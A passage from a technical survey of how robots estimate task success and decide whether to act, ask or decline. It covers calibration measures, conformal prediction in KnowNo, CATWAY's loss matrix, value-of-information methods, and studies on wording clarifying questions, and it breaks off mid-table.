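Robots A and B are both calibrated on these tasks, since their forecasts match the observed frequencies. But B's forecasts are less useful because they don't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. The Brier score penalises this as well as poor calibration. Robot C does distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but it is so overconfident that its score is worse than B's.

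Expected calibration error, another common measure, detects robot C's overconfidence but not robot B's failure to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. To calculate it, similar forecasts are grouped, and the gaps between each group's average forecast and observed success rate are averaged, weighted by group size. For robot C, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.30, so the error is 0.225.

Real forecasts can be about this bad. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) measured an error of 24.4% for assumption-alignment tracking on the block task. They reduced it to 1.8% with Platt calibration, which fits a curve to past outcomes and uses it to correct the robot's forecasts. For robot C, such a curve would turn 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.40.

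This correction leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged, so it cannot help a robot that confuses easy and hard tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second model to estimate whether each forecast of success or failure was correct. Its inputs are the situation's similarity to past ones, the forecast's confidence level, and two measures of progress. Its calibration error was 2.6%, and it was good at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Some of this benefit is available only after the robot has started, because the model uses progress as an input.

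Some vision-language-action models assign probabilities to possible movements. If a model was trained on demonstrations, these probabilities estimate how likely a person would be to make each movement in a similar scene, not how likely the task is to succeed. The model may assign a high probability to reaching forward even if the mug is beyond the robot's reach. Engineers would have to compare these probabilities with actual outcomes before using them to forecast success.

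### What happens in new surroundings

A calibration measurement applies only to the conditions in which it was made. Suppose robot A moves to a darker kitchen, where it succeeds at two of the five easy tasks and one of the five hard ones. If it still forecasts 0.80 for the easy tasks and 0.40 for the hard ones, its Brier score rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 0.5 every time.

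A robot can recognise that something is wrong and still misjudge how much it matters. In one of the maze experiments by Cao and colleagues, the robot's wheels began to pull so strongly to one side that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the problem, but the robot continued to predict for some time that it would arrive. Its past runs included only milder drift, so estimates based on even the most similar ones were probably far too optimistic.

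Moving a model to a different robot can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues trained their model on a simulated arm, then used it on a different, real arm without retraining. They had independent checks for 239 of the proposed placements. The model predicted that a path existed for 46 of these, but only 13 of those 46 passed the checks for the new arm. Its rejections were much more reliable, with 190 of 193 correct.

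One safeguard is to estimate how unfamiliar the situation is. The second model in the calibration study does this by measuring the distance to the most similar past cases. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes another method, which trains several Q-functions and measures how much their values differ, because a single Q-function can give a very high value for a situation unlike any in its training.

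The thesis tested a related measure of uncertainty in the packing task. Some blocks were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot, situations the skills had not encountered in training. Discarding the plans with the most uncertain estimates greatly improved the success rate. In the hook task, where the robot succeeded 97% of the time without this filter, adding the filter made the results slightly worse.

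A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar scene. A new tablecloth may change most of the camera image without affecting the grasp, while a mug turned by a few degrees may look almost the same but be much harder to hold. If the robot has never worked in similar conditions, it should report that its estimate of success is unreliable rather than just lower the estimate. It needs some attempts in the new conditions to recalibrate its estimates.

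### Forecasts and failure detectors

Many systems described as failure predictors work only after the robot has begun to act. One example is *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026), which monitors relationships that matter for the task, such as the position of the gripper relative to an object. It compares them with those at the same stage of successful demonstrations and raises an alarm if an important one looks unusual. This is meant to prevent alarms over harmless changes elsewhere in the scene.

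In three real tasks, the system reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4%, against 65.2% for the best alternative tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. This figure is not comparable with the 80.1% for scoring planned movements, because a detector uses information from the attempt in progress, which is not available for a forecast.

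A detector may register a slip early enough for the robot to put the green mug down. But to warn the person before setting off, the robot needs a forecast based only on the scene, the order, its plan and its past experience.

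## Deciding whether to act, ask or decline

Once a robot has estimated whether a task is possible and how well it would go, it has to decide whether to act, ask or decline. A household robot that asks about every mug will annoy people, but one that never asks will eventually bring the wrong mug or break one. Early methods for robots that plan with language models only let the robot choose between acting and asking. Newer methods also let it decline, and they compare the options by how bad each kind of mistake would be.

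### KnowNo: act only if one option remains

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented a method called KnowNo in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model reads the order and a description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to pick the right letter, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

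Language models are often too confident, so KnowNo doesn't take the scores at face value. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a shortlist:

1. Collect *N* example scenarios like those the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right option in each.
2. For each example, calculate 1 minus the score of the right option. A high value means that the model gave the right option little credit.
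3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the values from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask a person.

Suppose there are 99 examples and the acceptable error rate is 15%. The position is then 100 × 0.85 = 85. If the 85th value is 0.70, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. With two blue mugs on the counter, the left one might score 0.50 and the right one 0.42. Both stay on the shortlist, so the robot asks. If there is only one blue mug and it scores 0.90, the robot goes ahead.

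The method works because the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples. Its value is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 85 at least 85% of the time. When it does, the right option is on the shortlist. The 85% is an average over all the sets of examples the engineers might have collected. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the target holds for 99% of such sets.

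The argument holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. Poor scores make the shortlists longer, so the robot asks more often. In a test with kitchen tasks, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 model and 86% with GPT-3.5, while the share of correct plans was about the same.

In another test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that its instructions only partly revealed. Its plans were right in 76% of trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

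### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal prediction only guarantees that the right option is usually on the shortlist. To extend this guarantee to completed tasks, Ren and colleagues assume that the description of the scene is correct, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. The last assumption mattered in their kitchen test, where the plans were right in 87% of cases, meeting the target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

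The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios. If three quarters of the orders are easy and the rest are hard, a robot could reach 85% by getting 95% of the easy ones right but only 55% of the hard ones.

The guarantees that come with a calibrated threshold no longer hold when conditions change. If a robot calibrated in a kitchen with four mugs moves to one with twenty, the old threshold could be quite wrong. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, writes that the guarantees "collapse", and proposes measuring what has changed, such as the density of traffic, and generating new calibration data to match. This only helps if engineers can identify and measure the change.

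KnowNo also has no option to decline, although the person can stop the robot. In the example of the blue mug on the high shelf, all the steps the model lists may be wrong, because the robot cannot get the mug. Option E is meant for such cases, but it helps only if it reaches the shortlist. If the model has no information about the shelf's height, it might give "take the blue mug from the shelf" a score of 0.95. That option would then be the only one on the shortlist, and the robot would start the task. Even if E did reach the shortlist, the robot would ask the person for the missing step, and no step would work.

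Conformal methods did poorly in later tests on harder tasks. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, one clear and one ambiguous, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when there are several. They tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models. The robot typically either never asked or always asked, whether or not the task was ambiguous. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" was more accurate in most cases. These models are now old, but the result shows that a valid guarantee does not ensure that a robot asks at the right moments.

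*Introspective Planning* (2024) reduced the number of needless questions by having the model reason about its uncertainty before it scored the options. It still treated the options as mutually exclusive, and an attempt to allow several right answers produced very long shortlists.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the assumption that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. The robot samples ten possible movements from its learned policy, predicts the outcome of each with a world model and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes. It draws the shortlist from these descriptions plus "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out, and if several options remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and learns from the correction. This training changes how the policy behaves,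 so the researchers calibrate the system again.

The vision-language model tended to be overconfident here too. When all ten movements put a block in the right-hand hole and the order was to use the hole on the person's "dominant-hand side", the model favoured the right-hand hole and did not account for the possibility that the person was left-handed. It did better when it first had to list what the person might mean. With a real arm sorting cups into bins, the complete method succeeded on ambiguous orders 15 percentage points more often than an uncalibrated version. The method would suit a robot that grasps clumsily, but a person's corrections cannot help if the arm is too short to reach a 1.6 m shelf.

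### CATWAY: choosing the smallest expected loss

A robot that only counts the options on a shortlist treats all mistakes alike. Bringing the wrong mug is a nuisance, though, while handing hot tea to a toddler could cause serious burns. CATWAY, the method by Derner that sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe, takes this into account with a loss matrix. The matrix gives a cost for each action in each of the four conditions:

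| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Decline | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each choice is scored by how bad it is, with a needless question about a clear order scoring 1. Carrying out an unsafe order scores 20, and declining a clear order scores 4. Asking about an unsafe order scores 2 because the person may insist and the robot may then give in.

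The robot never knows the condition for certain, so it needs a probability for each. It multiplies these by the costs and chooses the action with the smallest expected loss:

expected loss of action *a* = Σ λ(*a* | *c*) × *p*(*c*)

Here λ(*a* | *c*) is the cost in the matrix for action *a* in condition *c*, and *p*(*c*) is the probability of that condition. The table applies the rule to three cases:

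| Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe | Loss if it acts | Loss if it asks | Loss if it declines | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 3.66 | Act |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 2.95 | Ask |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.65 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Decline |

The top row could describe an order for the green mug on the counter. The middle row might be an order to take a child a blue mug, which may contain something hot, from a shelf near the limit of the robot's reach. The loss from acting is 5 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.85, and more than half of it comes from the 5% chance that the order is unsafe. If that 5% were added to "clear" instead, the loss would be 0.85 from acting and 0.95 from asking, so the robot would act. The bottom row fits the blue mug on the 1.6 m shelf.

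Comparing the expected losses in general gives two simple conditions. The robot acts if

*p*(clear) > 5 *p*(ambiguous) + 2 *p*(infeasible) + 18 *p*(unsafe)

and declines if

4 *p*(infeasible) + 5 *p*(unsafe) > 3.

The robot asks in all other cases. If it is sure that an order is either clear or infeasible, it acts when the probability that the order is clear is above 2/3 and declines when that probability is below 1/4. If the order is either clear or unsafe, the robot acts only when the probability of clear is above 18/19, or about 95%. If the order is either clear or ambiguous, the robot never declines, because asking carries a smaller penalty than declining in both cases.

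In CATWAY, an operator can change the penalty for an error, and the conditions change with it, without retraining. If the penalty for carrying out an unsafe order is 50 instead of 20, the number 18 in the condition for acting becomes 48. The condition for declining stays the same, so the robot asks in some cases where it would have acted before. CLARA, the older system that separates ambiguous from infeasible commands, does not base its uncertainty threshold on the penalties for errors.

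### Why ten identical answers are weak evidence

The rule depends on good probabilities, but many language models don't provide the probabilities behind their answers. A common substitute is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often each answer comes up. CATWAY has the model classify each order ten times, with some randomness in its answers.

Ten answers from one model are not independent, so if one answer misses the height of the shelf, the other nine probably will too. In Derner's calibration data, all ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the orders, depending on the model. When Google's Gemma 4 31B was used without a reasoning step, its ten answers unanimously classified 199 household test orders as clear and were wrong about 38 of them.

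A common way to turn votes into probabilities is to add a small number ν of imaginary votes to each condition, much like the imaginary attempts that correct a robot's success record:

*p*(*c*) = (votes for *c* + ν) / (10 + 4ν)

With ten votes for "clear" and ν = 0.1, "clear" gets a probability of 97% and the other conditions about 1% each, so the robot acts. With ν = 0.5, "clear" gets 87.5% and the others about 4.2% each. Acting then has an expected loss of 1.17 and asking a loss of 1.00, so the robot asks. The robot switches from acting to asking at ν = 5/12. Above that value, a robot that relies on votes alone never carries out an order without asking first, however clear the order is.

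This happened with two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested. Their votes had often been wrong on household orders, so calibration set ν above 5/12. When Derner then tested Gemma on orders for other robots, its 42 unanimous votes for "clear" were all correct, so every resulting question was unnecessary.

CATWAY therefore has the model give one more answer, in which it rates the order's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. These graded scores can reveal doubts that a unanimous vote hides. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting categories, combines the votes and scores:

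*p*(*c*) = exp(*w*_c · *x* + *b*_c) / Σ exp(*w*_k · *x* + *b*_k)

Here *x* contains the logarithms of the four vote probabilities and the three graded scores, seven numbers in all. The sum runs over all four conditions *k*. The weights *w* and constants *b* are fitted to 432 household orders with known conditions. They determine how likely "clear" is when the vote for it is unanimous but the infeasibility score is, say, 0.6. For Gemma without reasoning, leaving out the graded scores raised the average loss in the new settings from 0.028 to 0.254.

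### How well CATWAY did

Derner fitted the method on household orders and tested it unchanged on three sets: 441 other household orders, 181 orders for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 smart-home navigation orders from TRUST-NAV, a benchmark by other researchers. The models were Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. The table gives the average loss per order, and lower is better.

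| Method | Model answers per order | Household | Factory and delivery | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| CATWAY-Lite (stated probabilities and graded scores) | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Conformal shortlist based on votes | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Act on the likeliest condition if it is probable enough, otherwise ask | 10 | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |
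| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Direct prompt: execute, ask or refuse | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

On household orders, CATWAY's mistakes counted as much as about 28 needless questions per 100 orders, compared with 83 for the direct prompt. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe orders with any model. But the direct prompt carried out an unsafe order in only one of its 852 decisions on them, so most of its total came from other errors, such as acting on ambiguous or infeasible orders.

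CATWAY's lower loss comes with more questions. It asked questions about 29% of the household orders and carried out 72% of the clear ones, while the direct prompt asked about 23% and carried out 92%. Only 41% of the household test orders were clear. In a home where nearly all orders are clear, the extra questions could outweigh the benefit unless the method were refitted to that mix of orders.

The advantage over simpler methods mostly disappeared outside the household set. In the factory and delivery settings, the conformal shortlist did almost as well, and on TRUST-NAV it had a slightly lower loss, but neither difference was statistically significant. The shortlist worked well even though it had no valid guarantee in these new settings. The new orders were also easier for the models to classify, which left less room for improvement. On this evidence, the graded scores and the loss matrix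 matter most when the models are often wrong.

The comparison with the direct prompt is also somewhat uneven. CATWAY learned from 432 labelled orders and chose its actions with the same matrix that Derner used for scoring, whereas the direct prompt had neither. Derner chose the final version by applying a fixed rule to calibration data, but wrote that rule after seeing test results.

The tests used only text, with no robot moving. The models read lists of objects and skills, and a script answered their questions. The models were small, and stronger ones might need less help from a separate rule. The household set is also of limited use for the mug example, because every infeasible order in it asks for a variety of object that is missing, such as a different flavour or material, and none involves an object in plain view that the robot cannot reach.

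### What an answer is worth

In CATWAY's loss matrix, the cost of asking is fixed for each condition. A more exact method works out what the robot would do after each possible answer. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, give a clear example. A robot has dropped an object and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are:

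cost of acting = 11 − 10*p*

cost of asking = 6 − 1.5*p*

At *p* = 0.4, the loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. At *p* = 0.8, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The two losses are equal when *p* is about 0.59. If the question itself adds a loss of 1, the robot should ask whenever *p* is below 0.82. If it adds 6, the threshold falls to 0.24, and if it adds 10, the robot should never ask.

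Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six open vision-language models and stated the penalties in the prompt. Three of the models asked almost every time, even when the penalty for asking was far too high, and none adjusted sensibly to the penalty. The models' stated confidence did not help either. For every dropped object, Qwen2.5-VL rated its confidence at 50 out of 100 and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that engineers should base the decision on a model's measured accuracy and the stated penalties.

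Derner's results are more encouraging, since stating the costs in the prompt reduced the loss on household orders from 0.827 to 0.573. Outside the household set, this prompt did about as well as CATWAY for four of the six set-ups, three of which used a reasoning step. Newer models that reason may follow stated costs fairly well, but engineers would have to test each one.

A robot can also get information from its own sensors instead of asking a person. In Pathak and Krishna's calculations, checking the force sensors carried a penalty of 0.5, and for four of the models this became the best choice once the penalty for asking a question reached 6. A household robot should likewise measure the height of the shelf itself before it asks anybody.

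*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to open-ended requests. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the person might want and simulate the answers to a possible question. REVOIR estimates how good the best action would be after each answer, subtracts a penalty for the exchange, and asks only if the resulting value is higher than that of acting at once.

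REVOIR was tested on simulated cooking tasks in which the person had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when given examples of other people's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also satisfied about six percentage points more of the preferences than a system that always asked. A language model simulated the people, so real users may answer less helpfully.

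Asking is also less useful when the person can easily correct a mistake afterwards. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when the user could correct its answer. If a robot brings the wrong clean mug, the person can just send it back. But the robot can't undo emptying somebody's tea into the sink to free up a mug, so it makes sense to ask before doing that.

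*MIGU* (2026) uses a simpler version of this comparison for robot arms. The robot acts on the most likely interpretation of an order unless the best available yes-or-no question has a higher expected value. Its formula gives acting on the wrong interpretation a value of zero rather than a penalty, which is reasonable for moving blocks but not for carrying hot tea.

### Adding the chance of success

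CATWAY applies no penalty for acting on a clear order, so it ignores the chance that the robot will fail. A household robot should take that chance into account. Suppose it has established that the blue mug is out of reach and is considering the green one. Its plan for fetching the green mug succeeds with probability 0.684, as estimated earlier, and the person will accept that mug with probability 0.6. Bringing a mug the person accepts scores 8, bringing one they don't want scores -4, and a failure such as a broken mug scores -10. Asking a question subtracts 1, and declining scores 0.

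If the robot fetches the green mug without asking, the expected value is:

0.684 × (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4) − 0.316 × 10 ≈ −0.97

If it first asks whether the green mug would do, it makes the attempt only after a yes. A no leads to declining, which is worth 0:

−1 + 0.6 × (0.684 × 8 − 0.316 × 10) ≈ 0.39

Asking is therefore the best choice, declining comes second, and acting at once is worst. Asking keeps the robot from bringing a mug nobody wants and from risking a breakage to do so, but it doesn't make the robot less likely to drop a mug it does carry. The calculation assumes that the person answers truthfully and that the robot is equally likely to drop the mug whether or not they want it.

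Different costs or probabilities can make any of the three choices the best one:

| Change | Act at once | Ask first | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.97 | 0.39 | 0 | Ask |
| A question costs 2, because the person is on the phone | −0.97 | −0.61 | 0 | Decline |
| A failure costs 15, because the mug is an heirloom | −2.55 | −0.56 | 0 | Decline |
| A failure costs 4 and an unwanted mug 1, because the mug is plastic and the person is easygoing | 1.75 | 1.52 | 0 | Act |
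| The person accepts the green mug with probability 0.9 | 1.49 | 1.08 | 0 | Act |

With the original costs, the robot should decline if the chance that the person accepts the green mug is below about 0.43, ask if the chance is between 0.43 and 0.83, and act if it is higher. A robot that remembers earlier answers could therefore stop asking a person who has always accepted the green mug.

Asking is better than declining only if the plan's probability of success is above about 0.65, and the estimate, 0.684, is only slightly higher. That estimate comes from just 25 practice grasps, so the true probability could be as low as 0.52, in which case the attempt would not be worthwhile even if the person said yes. More practice grasps would do more to settle whether the robot should ask or decline than a more elaborate decision rule would.

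Giving declining a score of 0 is also a simplification, because the person still has no mug and may have to fetch one. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something over one that refused. A penalty for declining would make the robot more likely to ask or try.

### Who should set the costs

The loss assigned to each outcome reflects what people care about, so engineers cannot find it by testing the robot. Derner describes the loss matrix as a stated preference that the operator sets, but has not yet asked operators of real robots for their preferences. In REVOIR, the user can set these losses. KnowNo has a single setting, the acceptable error rate. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, gives the example of a user allowing a surgical robot far fewer errors than one that cleans a living room.

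In a home, it seems sensible to divide the responsibility for deciding how bad each outcome would be. The people who live there can best judge how annoying a question is and how much they mind getting the wrong mug, both of which can differ between people and change during the day. The owner of the heirloom should decide how bad breaking it would be, even if a guest asks for the tea. The manufacturer or a regulator should set a minimum weight that the robot gives to injuring somebody, which users can raise but not lower. Otherwise, a person who is tired of questions could make the robot less careful around a child.

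Few people could say offhand whether the penalty for a broken mug should be 10 or 15. They could more easily say how many unnecessary questions they would put up with to avoid one broken mug, and the answer gives the ratio of the two penalties. The robot could also show them what it would do in a few familiar situations under the penalties they have chosen. If it would ask before bringing a glass of water, the penalty for a question is probably too low.

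## Asking a clarifying question and using the answer

A robot's clarifying question should get an answer that settles what to do. A good question shows the person what the robot has understood, names what is missing and takes only a few words to answer. For example, if there are two blue mugs on the counter, the robot could ask, "Would you like the blue mug by the kettle or the one by the sink?" The person can tell that the robot means to bring a blue mug and has found two, and can answer "the sink".

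### Four forms of question

| Form | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you mean?" | The robot misheard the order or could make no sense of it |
| Yes/no question | "Would you like the blue mug by the kettle?" | One reading is much likelier than the others, but a mistake would be costly |
| Choice | "Would you like the blue mug by the kettle or the one by the sink?" | Two readings are about equally likely, and the robot can carry out both |
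| Question that states the obstacle | "The blue mug is on a shelf too high for me. Would the green one on the counter do?" | The robot cannot carry out any reading |

An open question leaves the person to guess what went wrong, and many people would repeat the order. A yes/no question is easy to answer, but the robot may need several. If four mugs are equally likely and the robot asks about them one at a time, it needs 2.25 questions on average, or 3.3 with six mugs. Offering a choice takes one question, but a long list of options is tiresome to hear. When the only blue mug is on the 1.6 m shelf, the robot needs the last form.

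### From two possible mugs to a question

Williams, Yazdani and colleagues (2018), in *Dempster-Shafer theoretic resolution of referential ambiguity*, divide the work of asking into six stages. For the mugs, these might go as follows:

1. Identify the uncertainty. The robot finds that two objects fit "the blue mug".
2. Decide whether to ask now. If the person is talking to somebody else, the robot may have to wait.
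3. Choose the type of utterance, which depends partly on the robot's relationship with the person.
4. Select the content, here the two mugs and their positions.
5. Put it into words.
6. Speak.

The first stage has to deal with two kinds of ambiguity. "Can you get the blue mug?" could be a question about the robot's abilities or a polite order, and either way the robot has to work out which mug it refers to. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) describes how the same robot software, DIARC, finds the object. It searches through possible matches between the words and the objects it knows, calculates a probability for each and drops those below a threshold. If several remain, the order is ambiguous. If none fits, the software can create a placeholder for an object the robot has not seen yet.

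The system infers the speaker's intent using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of representing uncertainty that can give weight to a set of possibilities as a whole. If a robot knows only that the person wants one of two mugs, it can assign all its belief to the pair without treating each mug as 50% likely.

To find out how such questions should be worded, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine telling a robot to "pick up the mug" when there were mugs of several colours on the table. For each number of mugs, people chose between a question that listed every mug and "Which mug would you like?"

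| Mugs on the table | Preferred the list |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 10% |

In addition, 80% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" The first version shows that the robot knows it should bring something, though Williams and colleagues concede that people may have liked it because it is more polite. They recommend that the robot list the options when there are two objects and ask a more general question when there are three or more.

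With 30 people, the true share behind the 70% could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 83%, but the drop from two mugs to three is too large to be chance. The participants were also asked to assume that they could see all the mugs. A person on the sofa who cannot see the counter may need a longer list to know what is there.

### What people would have a robot say

In *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, Marge and Rudnicky (2015) showed 30 participants a simulated search-and-rescue robot moving through a building. The participants heard a distant operator give the robot an order, such as "Move to the table", and typed what it should answer. Each participant saw 25 of the 50 scenes, which gave 750 replies. Half of the 50 scenes were ambiguous, 15 were impossible and 10 had no problem. In the impossible scenes, either nothing matched the order or the robot had no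 way to reach its destination.

People missed the problem in 5% of their replies to ambiguous orders but 22% of their replies to impossible ones, mostly by answering as if the robot could comply. To recognise an impossible order, they had to remember what the robot could do as well as look at the scene. People who give orders to a household robot have the same difficulty.

When two objects matched the order, 74% of the replies that recognised the ambiguity offered a choice, 14% asked a yes/no question and 12% asked a general question. Marge and Rudnicky had expected yes/no questions to be more common because they are shorter. When three objects matched, about 64% of replies still offered a choice, compared with the 20% of people who preferred a list of three in the mug study.

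The instructions probably explain part of this difference. Marge and Rudnicky told participants to write questions that the operator could answer without a follow-up, and ruled out "Which one?" on its own. They also counted a question about a property, such as colour, as a choice. Their operator was not at the scene, so a list gave useful information about it. The two studies support offering a choice between two objects, but they don't establish what a robot should do when there are three.

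People mostly told objects apart by how they looked. Of the properties they mentioned, 59% were colour or size, 30% were the object's position relative to the robot, 9.5% were its nearness to other objects, and 1% were whether the robot had visited it before. "The blue one" is therefore a better description than "the one I washed yesterday" if only one object is blue.

For impossible orders, Marge and Rudnicky sorted the 175 replies that recognised the problem by what the robot would do next:

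| Reply to an impossible order | Share |
|---|---|
| Proposes another object | 41% |
| Expresses uncertainty about what to do | 32% |
| Asks for more details | 24% |
| Asks the operator to change something in the surroundings | 3% |

About a third of these replies combined a statement with a question, usually naming the problem and then asking about it. One participant had the robot say that there was no lamp behind it and ask whether to go to the lamp in front (the fourth form in the table of questions). Requests for physical help were rare, perhaps because the operator was not in the building, whereas somebody in the same kitchen could easily take down a mug. The study shows what people think a robot should say, but it did not test whether those replies work, since nobody answered them.

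A follow-up, *Miscommunication Detection and Recovery in Situated Human–Robot Dialogue* (2019), tested a virtual robot that learns how to respond. When it gets an ambiguous or impossible order, it looks at how it resolved similar situations in the past. The researchers first trained it on crowdsourced replies, then added its conversations with six people who used it over a longer period. Versions adapted to one user had the most efficient conversations, while a general version agreed best with human judges. Six people provide only weak evidence, but it is plausible that a household robot should learn how much detail each person wants.

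### Choosing what to ask about

If somebody just says "bring me a mug" and there are four, the robot could ask about colour, size or something else. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, choose the property *a* whose answer should remove the most uncertainty about the set of candidates *C*:

IG(*a*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *a*)

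Here *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty before the question and *H*(*C* | *a*) is the average uncertainty left after the answer. For *N* equally likely objects, *H* is log₂ *N* bits. Suppose two of the four mugs are blue, one is green and one is white, while three are large and one is small. The robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If it asks about colour, half the time the answer will be "blue", which leaves two mugs, or 1 bit. Either of the other answers leaves one mug and no uncertainty. The average left is 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1.5 bits. A question about size gains only 0.81 bits, because the likely answer, "large", leaves three mugs.

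When two properties have the same gain, the robot picks the one that people find easier to recall. To find out which properties those are, Terashima and colleagues had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's features by how memorable and useful they were. Colour ranked first and size last for cups, and the text on the cover ranked first for books.

In scenes where one well-chosen question was enough, people's answers to this method's questions led to the right object 88.5% of the time. The figure was 79.4% when a vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote questions freely, and 73.7% when the model had to choose a single property itself. People also found the method's questions the easiest to answer. But the study didn't compare the method with information gain alone, so the results don't show how much the recall ranking helped. Participants had the picture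 in front of them when they answered, unlike somebody trying to remember a cupboard in another room.

A robot should also avoid offering things it cannot do. *CIRRA* (2026), a system for household robots that receive new orders while working on old ones, puts a few possible readings in each question. It includes only readings that fit the robot's skills, the known locations in the home and the current situation. However, a list of skills is not enough to rule out a mug that is out of reach on a high shelf, because the robot may be able to pick up mugs elsewhere.

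Sometimes the robot can find the answer by looking. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish facts that the camera has not captured yet, such as the text on the back of a box, from wishes that only the person knows. They tested a robot arm with a camera on its hand in nine tabletop scenes. It could move the camera, ask a question or select an object. For comparison, they ran three other methods in the same scenes, for 36 trials in all. Two of those methods could ask but not move the camera, and the third could do neither.

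In five scenes, another view could settle which object the person wanted. The robot that moved its camera identified all five objects without asking, and both methods that could only ask also identified all five, with one question each. Looking can take more effort than asking. In one scene, the robot needed 16 extra views to find the volume number on a book. In two other scenes, the robot had to move its camera because the requested medicine was out of view at the start. It found the medicine both times, while the methods with a fixed view failed.

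A robot can also ask a better question if it looks more closely first. In a scene with three medicine boxes, one of the methods with a fixed view asked whether the person meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". The robot that had taken a closer look could list the medicines by name, and the person replied that they wanted something for their stomach.

### What a question implies about willingness

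Suppose two blue mugs, one striped and one plain, are on a shelf too high for the robot to reach. The robot asks which one the person wants, the person says "the plain one", and the robot replies that it cannot reach it. The person could reasonably conclude that the robot can reach the striped one, because asking which of two requests somebody means suggests that the robot is willing and able to carry out at least one of them.

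Jackson and Williams explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. People expect a cooperative speaker to ask only for information that is relevant and necessary, so they assume the answer to a robot's question matters, even when the robot will refuse either way. The misunderstanding is more serious when the order is immoral. A robot told to punch "the student" might ask whether the person means Alice or Bob, then refuse to punch Alice, which leaves open the possibility that it would punch Bob. In earlier experiments they cite, people who had watched such exchanges thought the robot would find the act more acceptable, and also found it more acceptable themselves.

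Many robots make this mistake because their software asks as soon as it detects an ambiguity and checks the order only after the person has answered. Jackson and Williams reverse the sequence:

1. List all the readings of the order.
2. For each reading, make a temporary copy of the robot's model of the world and look for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal in it. Reject the reading if a precondition does not hold or if the plan involves a forbidden action or state. Record the reason.
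3. Count the readings that remain. If there are none, explain why the robot cannot carry out each one. If there is one, state the assumption and start. If there are several, ask about those and leave out the rest.

Applied to the order "bring the blue mug" with two blue mugs in the kitchen, the method gives:

| Where the mugs are | What the robot does |
|---|---|
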